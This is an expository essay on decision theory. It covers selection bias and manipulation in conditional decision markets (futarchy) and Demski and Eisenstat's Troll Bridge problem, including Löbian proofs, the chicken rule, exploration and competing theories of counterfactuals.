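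Dynomight replies that letting the market decide doesn't help, and gives an example with two coins. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the more expensive tickets, and a ticket pays $1 if its coin lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails, so A is slightly better. But if traders expect someone to discover B's type before the market closes, they will pay more for B, because a B ticket pays $1 if B always lands heads and is refunded if B always lands tails, since its price then collapses and the organiser flips A instead.

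Bolton Bailey set up this market on Manifold, a forecasting site, and arranged for traders to learn B's type 24 hours before the close. As *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports, they soon bid B up to 90%. Hanson agrees that B's price was badly biased and models it by supposing that the organiser flips the wrong coin with probability α after the announcement. The fair price of a ticket on B before the announcement is then

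0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α]

This is $1 if α is zero, 93 cents if α is 10%, and 59 cents only if α is 50%, which means the announcement has no influence on the choice.

By the time Bailey's market closed, everyone knew B's type and the prices were right. So Dynomight described a version in which the error can last until the decision. Every day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1 the market closes at once, and on a 2 the organiser reveals B's type. Each is equally likely to happen first. If U is the price of B before either, a buyer breaks even when

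0.5 × (0.59 − U) + 0.5 × 0.59 × (1 − U) = 0

which gives a price of about 74 cents. A's tickets cost 60 cents, so if the market closes first, the organiser flips the worse coin.

Nate Soares objected in the comments that a trader can't count on other people's knowledge when her own bid would put an option in the lead. If she accidentally pushed a coin she considered bad into first place five minutes before the close, she should sell rather than infer that someone else knows something. He concluded that the prices of unlikely options can be wrong, but that this argument doesn't show that the market picks the wrong option. His objection holds for the last bid before a decision. With daily draws, though, a trader who thinks B has a 59% chance of heads can profit from pushing its price above 60 cents, because she may learn B's type before the market closes.

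Hanson's answer covers this case. The bias arises only when traders set prices, then information arrives, and then the organiser decides. An organiser who doesn't know when she will decide should hold a separate market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option, so that no information arrives between the prices and the choice. If she loses nothing by waiting, she should wait until she knows B's type and then flip the better coin, which gives her a 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6 ≈ 84% chance of heads. This seems a good answer for coins, but it requires the organiser to know of every moment when she might act, and to learn nothing herself between the market and the decision.

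Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can make traders always bid what they believe if a low closing price cancels all bets. Two sets of beliefs can agree about how likely a low closing price is and about everything that might happen after a high one, but disagree about how the coin would land after a low one. Any ticket then has the same expected payout under both sets, although they imply different chances of heads. The proof resembles Chen and colleagues' proof that full support is necessary. The published version at first assumed too little agreement between the two sets, and Dynomight corrected it after a reader noticed. Another reader replied that futarchy only has to rank the options correctly, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

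### Random choices as a remedy for selection

Randomising the choice and dividing payments by the probability of the option chosen also removes the selection bias, as long as the organiser's choice depends only on the final prices and the lottery. Suppose the organiser flips the coin with the cheaper tickets 5% of the time. Without the division, a ticket on B is worth 96 cents before the announcement, by Hanson's formula with α at 5%. With it, the case where B always lands heads adds 0.59 × (1 − U) to the expected profit of a buyer who pays U, and the case where B always lands tails subtracts 0.41 × U. Refunds no longer favour the buyer, because her rare losses are multiplied by 20. She breaks even at 59 cents, which is the causal probability.

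Hanson thinks random choices are effective but do a lot of harm. Rejecting a good change at random does less harm than making a bad one, so he suggests that a futarchy randomly reject 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, though not of what happens with one. A commenter asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on random rejection specifically. They would, unless the bets used multipliers. If 500 of 1,000 proposals look good according to market prices, the organiser rejects 25 of those at random and the other 500 because they look bad, so bets conditional on any rejection would mostly concern the 500 that look bad.

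*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that markets create this bias even when nobody has inside information. Its main example is a proposal to build an enormous bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. Traders who think a country would approve such a thing only in good times will treat approval as good news about the economy. Let welfare be 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, which are equally likely, and let the bull lower it by 5. If 80% of approvals would come in good times and 80% of rejections in bad times, then:

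E(U | approve) = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 − 5 = 85

E(U | reject) = 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60

The market approves the bull by a margin of 25. If a coin toss decides 5% of cases, the margin falls only to 23.5. In this example, the market would reject the bull only if the coin decided more than 83% of cases.

The essay calls the traders' belief a self-sustaining superstition. Hanson could reply that prices just before the decision already show whether approval is coming, so the approval itself adds no information. But if approval is nearly certain by then, bets on rejection will almost certainly be refunded, and nothing will correct the belief that rejection means a slump. The wealthy trader in a logical inductor sustains a false price in the same way. I think the essay goes too far when it concludes that no payout structure can both reward causal knowledge and let anyone act on it. Chen and colleagues'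 payments do both under their assumptions, though they require large multipliers and occasional bad choices. They also require that the outcome not depend on whether prices or the lottery determined the choice, an assumption that fails when a predictor rewards reliable behaviour.

Experience with real decision markets doesn't settle much. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* cites conditional markets at Ford in the mid-2000s, in which employees predicted how customers would rate features that the company might test. Cheap and medium-priced tickets sold for far too much. The essay's explanation is that traders expected Ford to test only promising features. But the economists who studied these markets learned that some of the features never reached customers, and that Ford may have unwound those trades instead of settling them at zero. On Manifold, traders played rock-paper-scissors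 against a user called Tumbles, using the most expensive move each round, and the traders won 4–3. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* doubts that this was a meaningful test, and players choosing at random would win such a series half the time.

*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) proposes replacing refunds with a joint market over decisions and outcomes. One ticket might pay $1 if the manager hires B and B finishes on time, and another if she hires B at all. Dividing the first ticket's price by the second's gives the conditional probability that B finishes on time if hired. This avoids cancelled bets, but unlikely options remain hard to price. If B has a 1% chance of getting the job, raising the conditional probability from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 0.3 cents to the first ticket's price.

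### Forecasters with interests of their own

An agent that estimates the value of its own acts may be badly wrong, but it has no motive to deceive itself. In a decision market, the forecasters want money, while the organiser wants a good decision. Randomisation therefore works differently for the agent and the market. An agent that explores learns about an act only by performing it. The manager's lottery improves the forecasts before she draws, because traders consider what they would lose if she hired B, so she benefits from their honesty even in the 95% of cases where she hires the favourite.

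Traders may also care which option wins. Chen and colleagues exclude such outside interests, but *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives an example in which they make manipulation worthwhile. A bad contractor, Pork, Inc., wants a government contract worth B dollars. The government settles bets only in the 1% of cases where it awards the contract by coin toss. In the other 99%, it refunds all bets but still follows the prices about 80% of the time. By keeping its own price highest, Pork wins the contract through the prices in 79.2% of cases and has its money at risk in only 0.5%. It could therefore stake up to 0.792B/0.005, or about 158 times the value of the contract, and still find manipulation worthwhile.

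Multiplying the settled bets by 200 would lower this limit, but Pork would still pay up to 79% of the contract's value to win it. Pork and anyone betting against it would also need deposits to cover losses of 200 times their stakes, and Chen and colleagues already regard large upfront costs as a drawback of their design. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how a project's proposer can raise the price of tokens conditional on approval without creating matching value for their holders, and concludes that human reviewers have to screen proposals.

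Hanson's advice to let insiders trade creates another conflict of interest. If the chair of the board has bet on Tesla's share price after a dismissal, she can decide whether those bets count. She then has a reason to choose whichever option makes her bets pay, as does the agent who buys a ticket on her own act.

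## Troll Bridge: a problem that punishes exploration

Randomising a decision market improves its forecasts only if an option has the same outcome whether the prices or the lottery selected it. In the Troll Bridge problem, the outcome of crossing depends on the agent's reason for crossing. The agent wants to cross a bridge that has a troll underneath. The troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion is worth −10, and taking a worse route through the stream is worth 0.

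Demski explains the problem in *Troll Bridge*. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat and, less certainly, the story to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. The problem began as an argument against using proof length to identify an act's real consequences. It also counts against forced exploration and against the chicken rule, which makes an agent take any act it has proved it won't take.

### An agent that proves the bridge will explode

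The simplest version uses the agent that solves the five-and-ten problem by performing the act with the best payoff it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA). If the two acts tie, it crosses. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Let L be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". Eisenstat's proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves L.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
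3. PA proves that staying pays 0, so the agent must have found a proof that crossing pays 0 or 10.
4. Crossing can't pay that amount and also −10, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
5. PA then proves every conditional that begins "if the agent crosses", including the one in which crossing pays 10.
6. The agent crosses whenever PA proves that crossing pays 10. PA can check that it has proved this, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
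7. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
8. Steps 1 to 7 show that if PA proves L, then L is true. PA can carry out these steps itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves L.

The agent finds the proof of L. If PA is consistent, it finds no better payoff for crossing, so it stays and gets 0.

*Troll Bridge* makes the first two suppositions in the opposite order and applies Löb's theorem while supposing that the agent crosses. A reader pointed out that this isn't valid in general. The order used here avoids the problem because L begins with "if the agent crosses". Steps 5 and 6, which the post leaves out, come from another reader.

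Demski objects to the agent's reason for not crossing, rather than to the decision itself. The agent could never have proved that the bridge was safe, because no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. But he thinks it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and instead it has a proof that the bridge would explode. It also reasons as if crossing the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

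One reader objected that the result depends on a detail of the agent's code. If the agent crossed by default when its search found nothing useful, the proof would fail, because crossing would no longer show that the agent had proved anything. Demski replied that the troll could be changed to blow up the bridge in that case too. The agent then no longer seems to control arithmetic, but it still rejects crossing because crossing would be a sign of its own bad reasoning. He said he hadn't checked the proof for this variant in detail.

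### A risk that the agent does not weigh

An agent that acts only on proofs can't take a calculated risk. An agent with probabilities should be able to, so its failure is more serious. Suppose its probabilities respect logic, meaning that it gives probability 1 to whatever is provable and 0 to whatever is refutable. It decides by three rules:

- If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses.
- If its probability of staying is 0, it stays.
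- Otherwise it takes the act with the higher evidential expectation, and stays if there is a tie.

The first two rules are a version of the chicken rule. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. The proof is shorter than before:

1. Suppose that L is provable.
2. Suppose that the agent crosses.
3. It does so either because its probability of crossing is 0 or because crossing has an evidential expectation above 0.
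4. By the first supposition, the agent is certain that crossing would pay −10, so crossing can't have an expectation above 0.
5. The agent must therefore have crossed because of the first rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.
6. So if L is provable, L is true, and by Löb's theorem L is provable.

Since L is provable, the agent gives no probability to crossing and receiving anything other than −10. As long as its probability of crossing is positive,

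E(U | cross) = (−10 × P(cross)) / P(cross) = −10

and it stays. It may be almost certain that its logic is consistent and that the chicken rule will never apply. But given that it crosses, it is certain that the chicken rule did apply. It resembles the driver who takes the early exit only when she is ill.

The proof uses the number −10 only in the fourth step, where it matters that −10 is below 0. A smaller loss would serve just as well. Compare the agent with one that simply weighs its chance of an explosion, q, and crosses if 10(1 − q) is greater than q times the cost:

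| Cost of an explosion | Worth crossing if q is below | E(U \| cross) for Eisenstat's agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | −10 | stays |
| 1 | 0.909 | −1 | stays |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999999 | −0.000001 | stays |

In the last row, the agent gives up 10 units to avoid losing a millionth of a unit. Demski calls this an outright mistake. If the agent's logic is consistent, the first rule never applies, and the troll would have let the agent cross.

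Demski thinks Troll Bridge makes the same point as the smoking lesion, but better. In both problems, an internal fault pushes the agent towards an act and also causes harm. The fault is a lesion in one and inconsistent logic in the other. The proof-based agent is a kind of EDT agent, since both add the act to what they know and see what follows. A smoker can notice her urge, and smoking then gives her no further evidence of the lesion. A consistent agent can't do the same in Troll Bridge, because it can't prove within its own logic that the logic is sound. Demski has often defended EDT against cases of this kind, but says those defences don't work against Troll Bridge.

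Several readers expected that uncertainty about logic would let the agent cross. One suggested that an agent 99% confident in its own consistency would cross because crossing has positive expected utility. Demski replied that an uncertain agent still believes a proof once it has seen one, so it would become certain of L. Another reader asked what "provable" means for an agent with limited time. If it means provable in PA, the agent might cross because it hasn't seen the proof yet. If it means provable within the agent's limited search, the usual form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski pointed to versions of the theorem for limited searches but admitted that the argument then needs further assumptions, because such a search might not find the right proof.

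An agent could also end up crossing if it were careless about logic, for instance if it kept some doubt about statements it had proved. Demski finds this unprincipled, because such doubts expose the agent to small sure losses. The agent therefore has a reason to remove them, and if it did, it would stop crossing. He wants an agent that fully accepts whatever it proves and still crosses.

### Crossing safely until the proof turns up

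When an agent uses forced exploration, it sometimes crosses the bridge because of a random number. The troll in this version of the problem counts that as a bad reason and blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses in order to explore. The agent therefore can't learn by exploring that the bridge is safe.

Demski argues that this is the same troll, not a harsher one. He connects the chicken rule to exploration through a series of small changes. The agent first takes an act if it has proved that it won't, then if it gives the act probability 0, then if it gives the act a probability below ε, and finally if a random number selects the act with probability ε. All four rules keep the agent from ruling out an act by making it take acts regardless of their merits.

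The proof changes only slightly. Suppose the agent has proved L for this round, that is, that crossing would pay −10. It also knows that staying pays 0, so it won't choose crossing for its payoff. It will cross only if it is exploring, or if its logic is inconsistent and the chicken rule applies. The bridge explodes in either case. So if L is provable for this round, it is true, and by Löb's theorem L is therefore provable.

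A logical inductor, which learns from experience as well as from proofs, behaves even more strangely. It may cross for a long time, earn 10 in nearly every round and apparently learn that crossing is safe, until one day it finds the proof and stops. (Demski leaves out the proof for this agent, which he describes as a little more complicated.) Suppose the agent explores in 1% of rounds and then tosses a coin to decide whether to cross. In 1,000 rounds, it explores 10 times and crosses in about 5 of those:

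| | Deliberate crossings | Exploratory crossings | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it finds the proof | 990, worth 10 each | 5, worth −10 each | 9,850 |
| After it finds the proof | none | 5, worth −10 each | −50 |

The earlier successes don't contradict the proof, which can apply only to rounds late enough for the agent to have found it. Once the agent stops crossing on purpose, it crosses only when it explores, so every crossing from then on ends in an explosion, which is consistent with what the agent proved.

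An ordinary reinforcement learner, which estimates the value of each act from past rewards without proving anything, can succeed or fail depending on its initial estimate for crossing. If the estimate is low, it crosses only to explore, the bridge explodes each time, and the estimate stays low. If the estimate is high, it crosses on purpose, receives 10 and keeps crossing. Eisenstat's agent, by contrast, refuses to cross whatever probabilities it starts with.

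If the troll punished every crossing not justified by a record of safe crossings, the learner would inevitably fail, because no agent could ever build up such a record. But Demski thinks this makes the problem uninteresting, since nothing is wrong with an agent that avoids a bridge that always explodes. In his view, a real Troll Bridge problem must defeat the agent whatever it initially believes, while leaving the impression that the agent could just cross and be fine.

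This doesn't show that learning systems are immune to the problem. Demski expects a very capable learner to reason logically somewhere inside, even if its training algorithm contains no logic, and one could then ask whether that reasoning handles the bridge correctly. He finds it plausible that training would discard any internal models that failed the test. The system would then cross, but no one would have learned how to reason correctly about the bridge.

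### Mistaken reasoning or an unfair problem

Some readers saw nothing wrong with the proof-based agent. Its reasoning sounds sensible in one reader's rough paraphrase: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved that my logic is consistent, but only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will explode.

Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She thinks that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she doesn't make the move. She treats the move as evidence about her own skill when she should be working out its consequences.

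The reader defended the player, arguing that if her skill varies from day to day, a foolish-looking move may be good evidence that she is having a bad day, so she should be careful about plans that require skill. Demski conceded this but still thought it would be crazy to expect to play badly after a move if the only thing wrong with the move was that one would play badly after it. He was open to the view that the proof-based agent doesn't make this mistake, because it can't prove the bridge safe, which is an independent reason not to cross. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, since it could cross as a calculated risk. It is certain of disaster only because of an argument that relies on that certainty.

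Another reader argued that the agent errs by reasoning about itself as an outside observer would. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it start across the bridge should infer that its logic has failed and expect an explosion. That inference is correct for the observer, but the agent shouldn't use it to decide whether to cross. Demski agreed. In the terms used for Newcomb's problem, the agent has a correct P(explosion | cross) but uses it where it needs P(explosion | do(cross)).

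A more radical defence is that the agent controls whether arithmetic is consistent. If PA proves that a rolling ball won't both stop and continue, and the ball does both, then the ball has made PA inconsistent. Similarly, an agent whose code implies that it won't cross makes PA inconsistent by crossing. The defender suggested that anyone who finds this silly doesn't really believe that PA might be inconsistent. Demski objected that the agent is certain of an explosion merely because it believes in one, and that this way of thinking leads to poor results, though he didn't find the idea absurd in itself.

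Demski reports that supporters of proof-based decision theory make a similar defence and conclude that the problem is unfair, and he regards this as the crux of the whole dispute. The complaint has some merit, because the troll responds to how the agent reasons and not just to what it does. But so do predictors that read an agent's code, and any agent that crosses this bridge because crossing looks best still gets 10. Fairness also depends on what counts as a bad reason for crossing. Demski says that the tested theory's own supporters should agree that the reason looks bad. Crossing because of inconsistent logic meets this standard for an agent that relies on proofs. Crossing at random is a less clear case, because those who favour forced exploration think the information justifies it.

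One reader proposed that the agent stop thinking when a line of thought looks dangerous, or return to its earlier beliefs after finding the proof. Demski replied that the proof is short, while an agent's early beliefs are unreliable until it has had time to improve them, so the agent would have to stop before its beliefs were good enough to base decisions on. If the agent instead returned to its earlier beliefs by forgetting the proof, it would find the proof again. It would therefore have to keep some record of why it went back, and it might work out the proof from that record.

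### Counterfactuals as opinions

Troll Bridge makes it hard to decide whether an agent should use the chicken rule. The rule guards against spurious proofs that lead an agent to turn down the ten, and Demski considers such proofs much more common than trolls. But an agent that uses the rule can convince itself not to cross the bridge. Demski thought one could conclude either that the problem is simply too hard or that agents need a proper account of what would follow from actions they don't take.

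Soares and Fallenstein had argued in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a decision theory for agents embedded in their surroundings needs *counterpossibles*, which are counterfactuals with a logically impossible premise. They discussed one approach based on causal diagrams and another based on proof search. Troll Bridge shows how proof search can go wrong. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) sets out a different approach, which starts by comparing two views of what counterfactuals are.

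On the *inferential theory*, an agent should reason about the consequences of an act exactly as it would reason about new information. Demski considers this the central intuition behind EDT. A Bayesian agent conditions on the act, and an agent that uses proofs adds the act to its axioms. But an agent that has proved "if I cross, the bridge explodes" and then adds "I cross" to what it knows must conclude that the bridge explodes. Nearly every form of the inferential theory therefore fails at Troll Bridge.

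The *subjective theory*, which Demski learned from Eisenstat, treats counterfactuals the way probability theory treats beliefs, rather than specifying a correct procedure for working them out. The axioms of probability require the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1, but they don't determine how likely rain is. Similarly, a theory of counterfactuals might impose only a few coherence requirements and leave almost everything to the agent.

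Demski's minimal requirement uses a basic counterfactual C(A|B), which can be read as "if B were done, A would hold":

C(A|B) and B imply A

If an agent believes that crossing would yield 10 and then crosses, it must either receive 10 or give up the belief. The agent can therefore test any counterfactual about an act by performing the act. If it doesn't perform the act, this requirement doesn't limit what it may believe about the outcome.

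Demski calls the theory that adds little or nothing to this requirement *permissive CDT*. The agent takes whichever act has the highest counterfactual expectation. It has no chicken rule or forced exploration, and it experiments only when the information seems worth the expected loss in utility.

Such an agent can cross the bridge, because the fourth step of the probabilistic proof no longer holds. That step moves from "the agent has proved that crossing yields −10" to "crossing doesn't look better to the agent than staying". But this agent judges crossing by its counterfactual expectation, which can still be 10 after such a proof. So even if L is provable, the agent may cross because crossing looks best. The troll allows crossing for that reason, so the payoff is 10. We then can't show that L is true if it is provable, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and the agent never proves L.

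Under this supposition, the agent would be certain both that crossing would pay 10, in the counterfactual sense, and that if it crosses, the payoff is −10. By Demski's requirement, these two beliefs imply that it doesn't cross, so it would cross while certain that it wouldn't. Demski accepts this consequence to get a solution, and the agent never actually ends up in this state, because the supposition is false.

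### Why the permissive version is not enough

Demski rejects permissive CDT mainly because it allows counterfactual and conditional expectations to differ. A bookmaker can then exploit agents who follow the theory by selling them a bet before they choose and buying it back while they are choosing. Eisenstat had favoured something like the permissive theory but came to agree with this objection.

Demski also thinks that a permissive agent can fail to learn from experience. He illustrates this with a small, repeated version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is perfect, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. Two hypotheses compete in a logical inductor's market. According to the physical hypothesis, the agent's choice can't affect the opaque box, so taking one box would pay 10p and taking both would pay 10p + 1, where p is the agent's probability of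 taking one box. According to the logical hypothesis, taking one box would pay 10 and taking both would pay 1.

Suppose the agent is evenly undecided, so the physical hypothesis values taking one box at $5 and taking both at $6, and suppose these values set the market's prices. A trader who believes the logical hypothesis pays $5 for a claim on the payoff of taking one box and sells a claim on the payoff of taking both for $6. The trader ought to make money, because the logical hypothesis will be right about whichever act the agent performs.

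If the agent takes one box and receives $10, the value of the trader's first claim rises to $10. But the physical hypothesis now implies that the opaque box was full and that taking both would have paid $11, so the other claim rises as well. If the agent takes both boxes and receives $1, the claims fall to $0 and $1:

| The agent takes | Claim on one box | Claim on both boxes | Trader's total | Total if claims on the untaken act were refunded |
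|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | gains $5 | loses $5 | $0 | gains $5 |
| Both boxes | loses $5 | gains $5 | $0 | gains $5 |

The trader's forecast of the agent's actual payoff is correct every time, but the trader earns nothing because the agent never observes anything that would settle claims about the untaken act. In a decision market, refunds protect false prices for options that nobody chooses. Here, the lack of refunds protects the worse hypothesis, while refunds would reward the better one.

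Demski presents this failure as something to investigate, not as a theorem. One reader doubted that the price of the untaken act has to move, since two traders who disagree about it would accept a wide range of prices. If the price did not move, the trader would profit from the other claim. Demski said he would be glad to be wrong, because he had been trying to show that the physical hypothesis would lose.

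Eisenstat at one point defended the agent's stubbornness. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box just as an experiment might reasonably suspect that the predictor rewards experiments and would leave the box empty if the agent took one box for the money. No experiment could refute this suspicion. Demski answers that an agent should be able to learn the right answer to the five-and-ten problem by trying both bills, and that a rule that let the agent keep such suspicions would prevent this learning.

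### Agreement without calculation

Demski's own proposal, *restrictive CDT*, lies between the two theories. Counterfactual expectations should agree with conditional expectations in fact, but the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other. They can then come apart under a false supposition, which is all that Troll Bridge requires:

| | Conditional expectation of crossing | Counterfactual expectation of crossing |
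|---|---|---|
| What the agent actually believes | 10 | 10 |
| On the supposition that it has proved L | −10 | 10 |

Under the supposition in the second row, the agent still crosses on purpose and the bridge holds, so the proof of L fails and the conditional expectation also stays at 10. The two expectations never differ, so the bookmaker never gets an opportunity to exploit the agent.

The example shows only that the combination is possible, because it assigns the agent the right values. A theory would have to explain why the two expectations agree in general. Demski wants requirements strong enough to make them converge as the agent gains experience, but not so strong that a proof of "if B, then A" forces the agent to accept C(A|B). The agreement would come mostly from experience. An agent that had safely crossed many similar bridges would come to expect 10 from crossing, whatever it could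 prove under some supposition.

He hadn't found such requirements by 2021, when he wrote that he had "not yet concretely constructed any way out". He listed open questions about what agents of this kind would learn, whether they would keep their decision theory if they could change it, and how they would respond to XOR Blackmail. He expected that any guarantee of learning would have to assume that no experiment does irreparable harm.

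One candidate is a new kind of conditional bet. An ordinary conditional bet, like the one in the football example, combines two tickets. Here, one pays $1 if the agent crosses safely, and the other returns the price if it stays. Once someone proves that crossing causes an explosion, the first ticket is worthless, even if the agent never crosses. Demski suggests binding the two tickets into a single contract that traders can't split and that the market settles only when the agent crosses or stays. A trader who sold this contract because of the proof would make money only if the agent crossed and the bridge exploded, and would lose money if the agent crossed safely.

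The contract would refund bets on acts the agent doesn't take, as the trader in the Newcomb example needs. But its price could differ from P(safe and cross) / P(cross) even when the agent may well cross. Demski would then be rejecting the ratio formula even where the denominator is positive, which he calls radical. He also expected an agent using these contracts to need the chicken rule, since a bet that is certain to be refunded has no useful price. Needing the rule needn't defeat the proposal, because the agent's reason for crossing could still be the contract's price rather than the rule. He later admitted to a reader that the idea "sounds like a huge hack".

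### New trolls

Readers soon looked for trolls that would defeat the proposal. One suggested a troll that blows up the bridge if the agent's counterfactuals don't fit reality, since the agent is supposed to want them to fit. Demski pointed out that the reader's first proof attempt assumed L was true because it was provable. The reader then objected that the agent could cross only by ignoring conclusive evidence that crossing yields −10.

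Demski agreed that the agent must be able to disregard such a proof when it chooses. He argued that any solution has to allow this, because Eisenstat had defeated the agent whose expectations always follow its proofs. For counterfactuals to fit reality, they must predict correctly whenever the agent performs the act, and crossing does pay 10. If a troll punished every agent whose counterfactuals departed from its proofs, no agent could cross safely, since agents that follow their proofs stay off the bridge. The right response to that troll would therefore be not to cross.

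A reader raised a more serious objection by making the troll's behavior depend on X, the system that produces the counterfactuals. If X resembles ordinary logic, it can be inconsistent, and a troll can blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses and X is inconsistent. Eisenstat's proof then works as before with X in place of PA. Separating counterfactuals from ordinary proofs therefore isn't enough, because X must also lack some feature of PA that the proof uses. The reader added that if anyone knew of a suitable logic without that feature, the agent could use it for everything and wouldn't need a separate system.

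Demski replied that the proof doesn't go through in the system he had in mind, which is too weak because it hardly constrains counterfactuals. But he called the worry serious. An agent that starts without any logic might come to trust something like PA, and the proof would then apply to it. His own proposal could fail in the same way if the wrong traders held the market's money at the start. He said he was making the definition of a rational agent broad enough to permit crossing, not blocking Troll Bridge problems.

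This falls well short of solving the problem, because a theory that merely permits crossing also permits an agent that starts out expecting −10 from crossing and stays put. The reader asked why anyone should expect a learner to find the right answer when nobody could say which inference in the proof was wrong. Demski did suspect one step, the inference from "the agent won't both cross and be safe" to "if it crossed, it wouldn't be safe". He also relied on his conjecture that a patient agent would keep testing any disagreement between its two expectations, but testing would help only if the troll didn't treat crossing to gain information as exploration. Otherwise, every test would end in an explosion.

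Another reader later outlined a theory that used a slightly different counterfactual. The reader expected an agent following the theory to cross the bridge, take one box in some versions of Newcomb's problem and avoid the Dutch book. The theory wasn't fully formalised and had no account of learning.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when agents preserve their own properties over time, a question related to one on Demski's 2021 list. Earlier work studied agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard, and Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle for them. Stuart Armstrong had observed that agents who reason with probabilities don't face this obstacle, and *Understanding Trust* sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory. But switching from proofs to probabilities doesn't help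 in Troll Bridge, because Löb's theorem is still an obstacle for an agent that is certain of whatever it has proved.
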